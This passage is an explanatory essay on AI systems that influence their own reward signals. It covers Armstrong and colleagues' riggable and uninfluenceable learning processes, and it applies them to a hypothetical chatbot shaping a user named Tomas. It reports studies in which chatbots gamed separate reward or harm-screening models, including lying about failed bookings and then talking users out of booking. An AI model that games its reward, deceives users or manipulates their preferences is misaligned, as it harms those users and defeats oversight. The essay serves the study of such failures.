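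The machine must therefore predict most of the answers, and nobody can check most of them against what the person would have said. One-step hypotheticals also limit only the influence of the questions, so if the chatbot has spent two years making Tomas comfortable with his new life, his first reaction this week will reflect that.

### Learning processes that the learner can't rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, asked what would stop a system from steering its own learning. In their main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and can ask either parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The researchers call this a *riggable* learning process.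 The child would ask the mother even if asking her took a point off the reward for either career, because 9 is still more than 1.

A process is *unriggable* if nothing the learner does can change what it expects to learn on average. Let $h_m$ be everything that has happened so far and $h_n$ a complete history of the interaction. After a complete history, the process assigns a probability to each possible reward function, and $e(h_n)$ is the average of those functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, for every $h_m$, the sum

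$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The gossip recommender fails this condition, because it can turn certain disapproval into certain approval.

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gets it for losing instead. Its chance of ending up with a reward for white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the reversal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

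Armstrong and colleagues therefore also define a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the learner's actions can reveal but can't determine it. If the child's parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what both already think.

The researchers compared the two kinds of learner on a small grid, with money in one square for the banker, a stethoscope in another for the doctor, and a parent in each of two others. They counted the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have said doctor, the riggable learner avoided them and went straight for the money. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued the money at half of the banker's reward of 10, which was more than the doctor's reward of 1. Judged by the mother's answer, it scored −0.1, whereas the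 uninfluenceable learner went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

A chatbot could treat Tomas in the same way. If it could predict that he would object to its influence, and a user who hadn't answered counted as half approving, it would do best never to raise the subject. (When the mother would have said banker, the riggable learner walked over to ask her even though it already knew the answer, because only a spoken answer counted. Some consent forms seem to work on the same principle.)

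A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a machine to maximise whatever reward they will write in an envelope an hour from now. The machine could forge the note. If the instruction refers instead to what the person *would* have written had nobody turned the machine on, forging the note achieves nothing.

For Tomas, this means using the meta-preferences he would have had without the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues use the same sort of baseline for natural-shifts reward, and this one is just as hard to estimate. It allows for more change than a fixed record would. If his sister would have persuaded him anyway that he needed fewer friends, the change counts. But if the chatbot changes his mind with a good argument he would never otherwise have heard, the change doesn't count, even if he would stand by it for the rest of his life.

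Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even a simple rule like "ask a parent" requires them to define "ask" and "parent". The designers of Tomas's chatbot would need to define what it means for him to mind something. If they got this wrong, they would want to correct it later, but a system that could influence the correction would have an incentive to do so.

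### Letting someone else ask

The company could have a separate system ask the questions, one that isn't rewarded for the answers. That system would have no incentive to ask leading questions or avoid the subject. But the chatbot would still have an incentive to influence Tomas's answers beforehand. The gossip recommender's plan earns the same points no matter who records the disapproval, because the plan works by changing the user.

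Keeping the model that judges behaviour separate from the chatbot being trained has had mixed results as a safeguard. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye, even though its reward model was separate. Williams and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations from training if the chatbot's behaviour seemed harmful. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Williams and colleagues think this would be harder to detect than a lie.

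They expect outside raters to be harder to game than users. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate a conversation, so it can use only tricks that work on most people. Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' preferences as their main source of reward, partly because signals from users were noisy. But an annotator who reads Tomas's conversations can judge whether the chatbot is flattering him and still may not know whether he wants to go on missing his friends. Only Tomas can say that, and the chatbot can study him.

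A stricter separation would keep the answers out of training. An independent body could question a sample of users once a year and publish the results. The chatbot would then get no reward for changing the answers, but the company would lose a source of information about what its users want. The company might also still use the results to choose between models.

Han and colleagues recommend something similar for hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in hearts, so they suggest checking its score, along with other tests, before releasing a new model. Using a test to pick the best of ten models optimizes for that test much less than training on it does. But if one of the ten happened to make people less bothered by losing interest in their friends, its users would probably give it the highest endorsement, and the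 company would have a good reason to release it.
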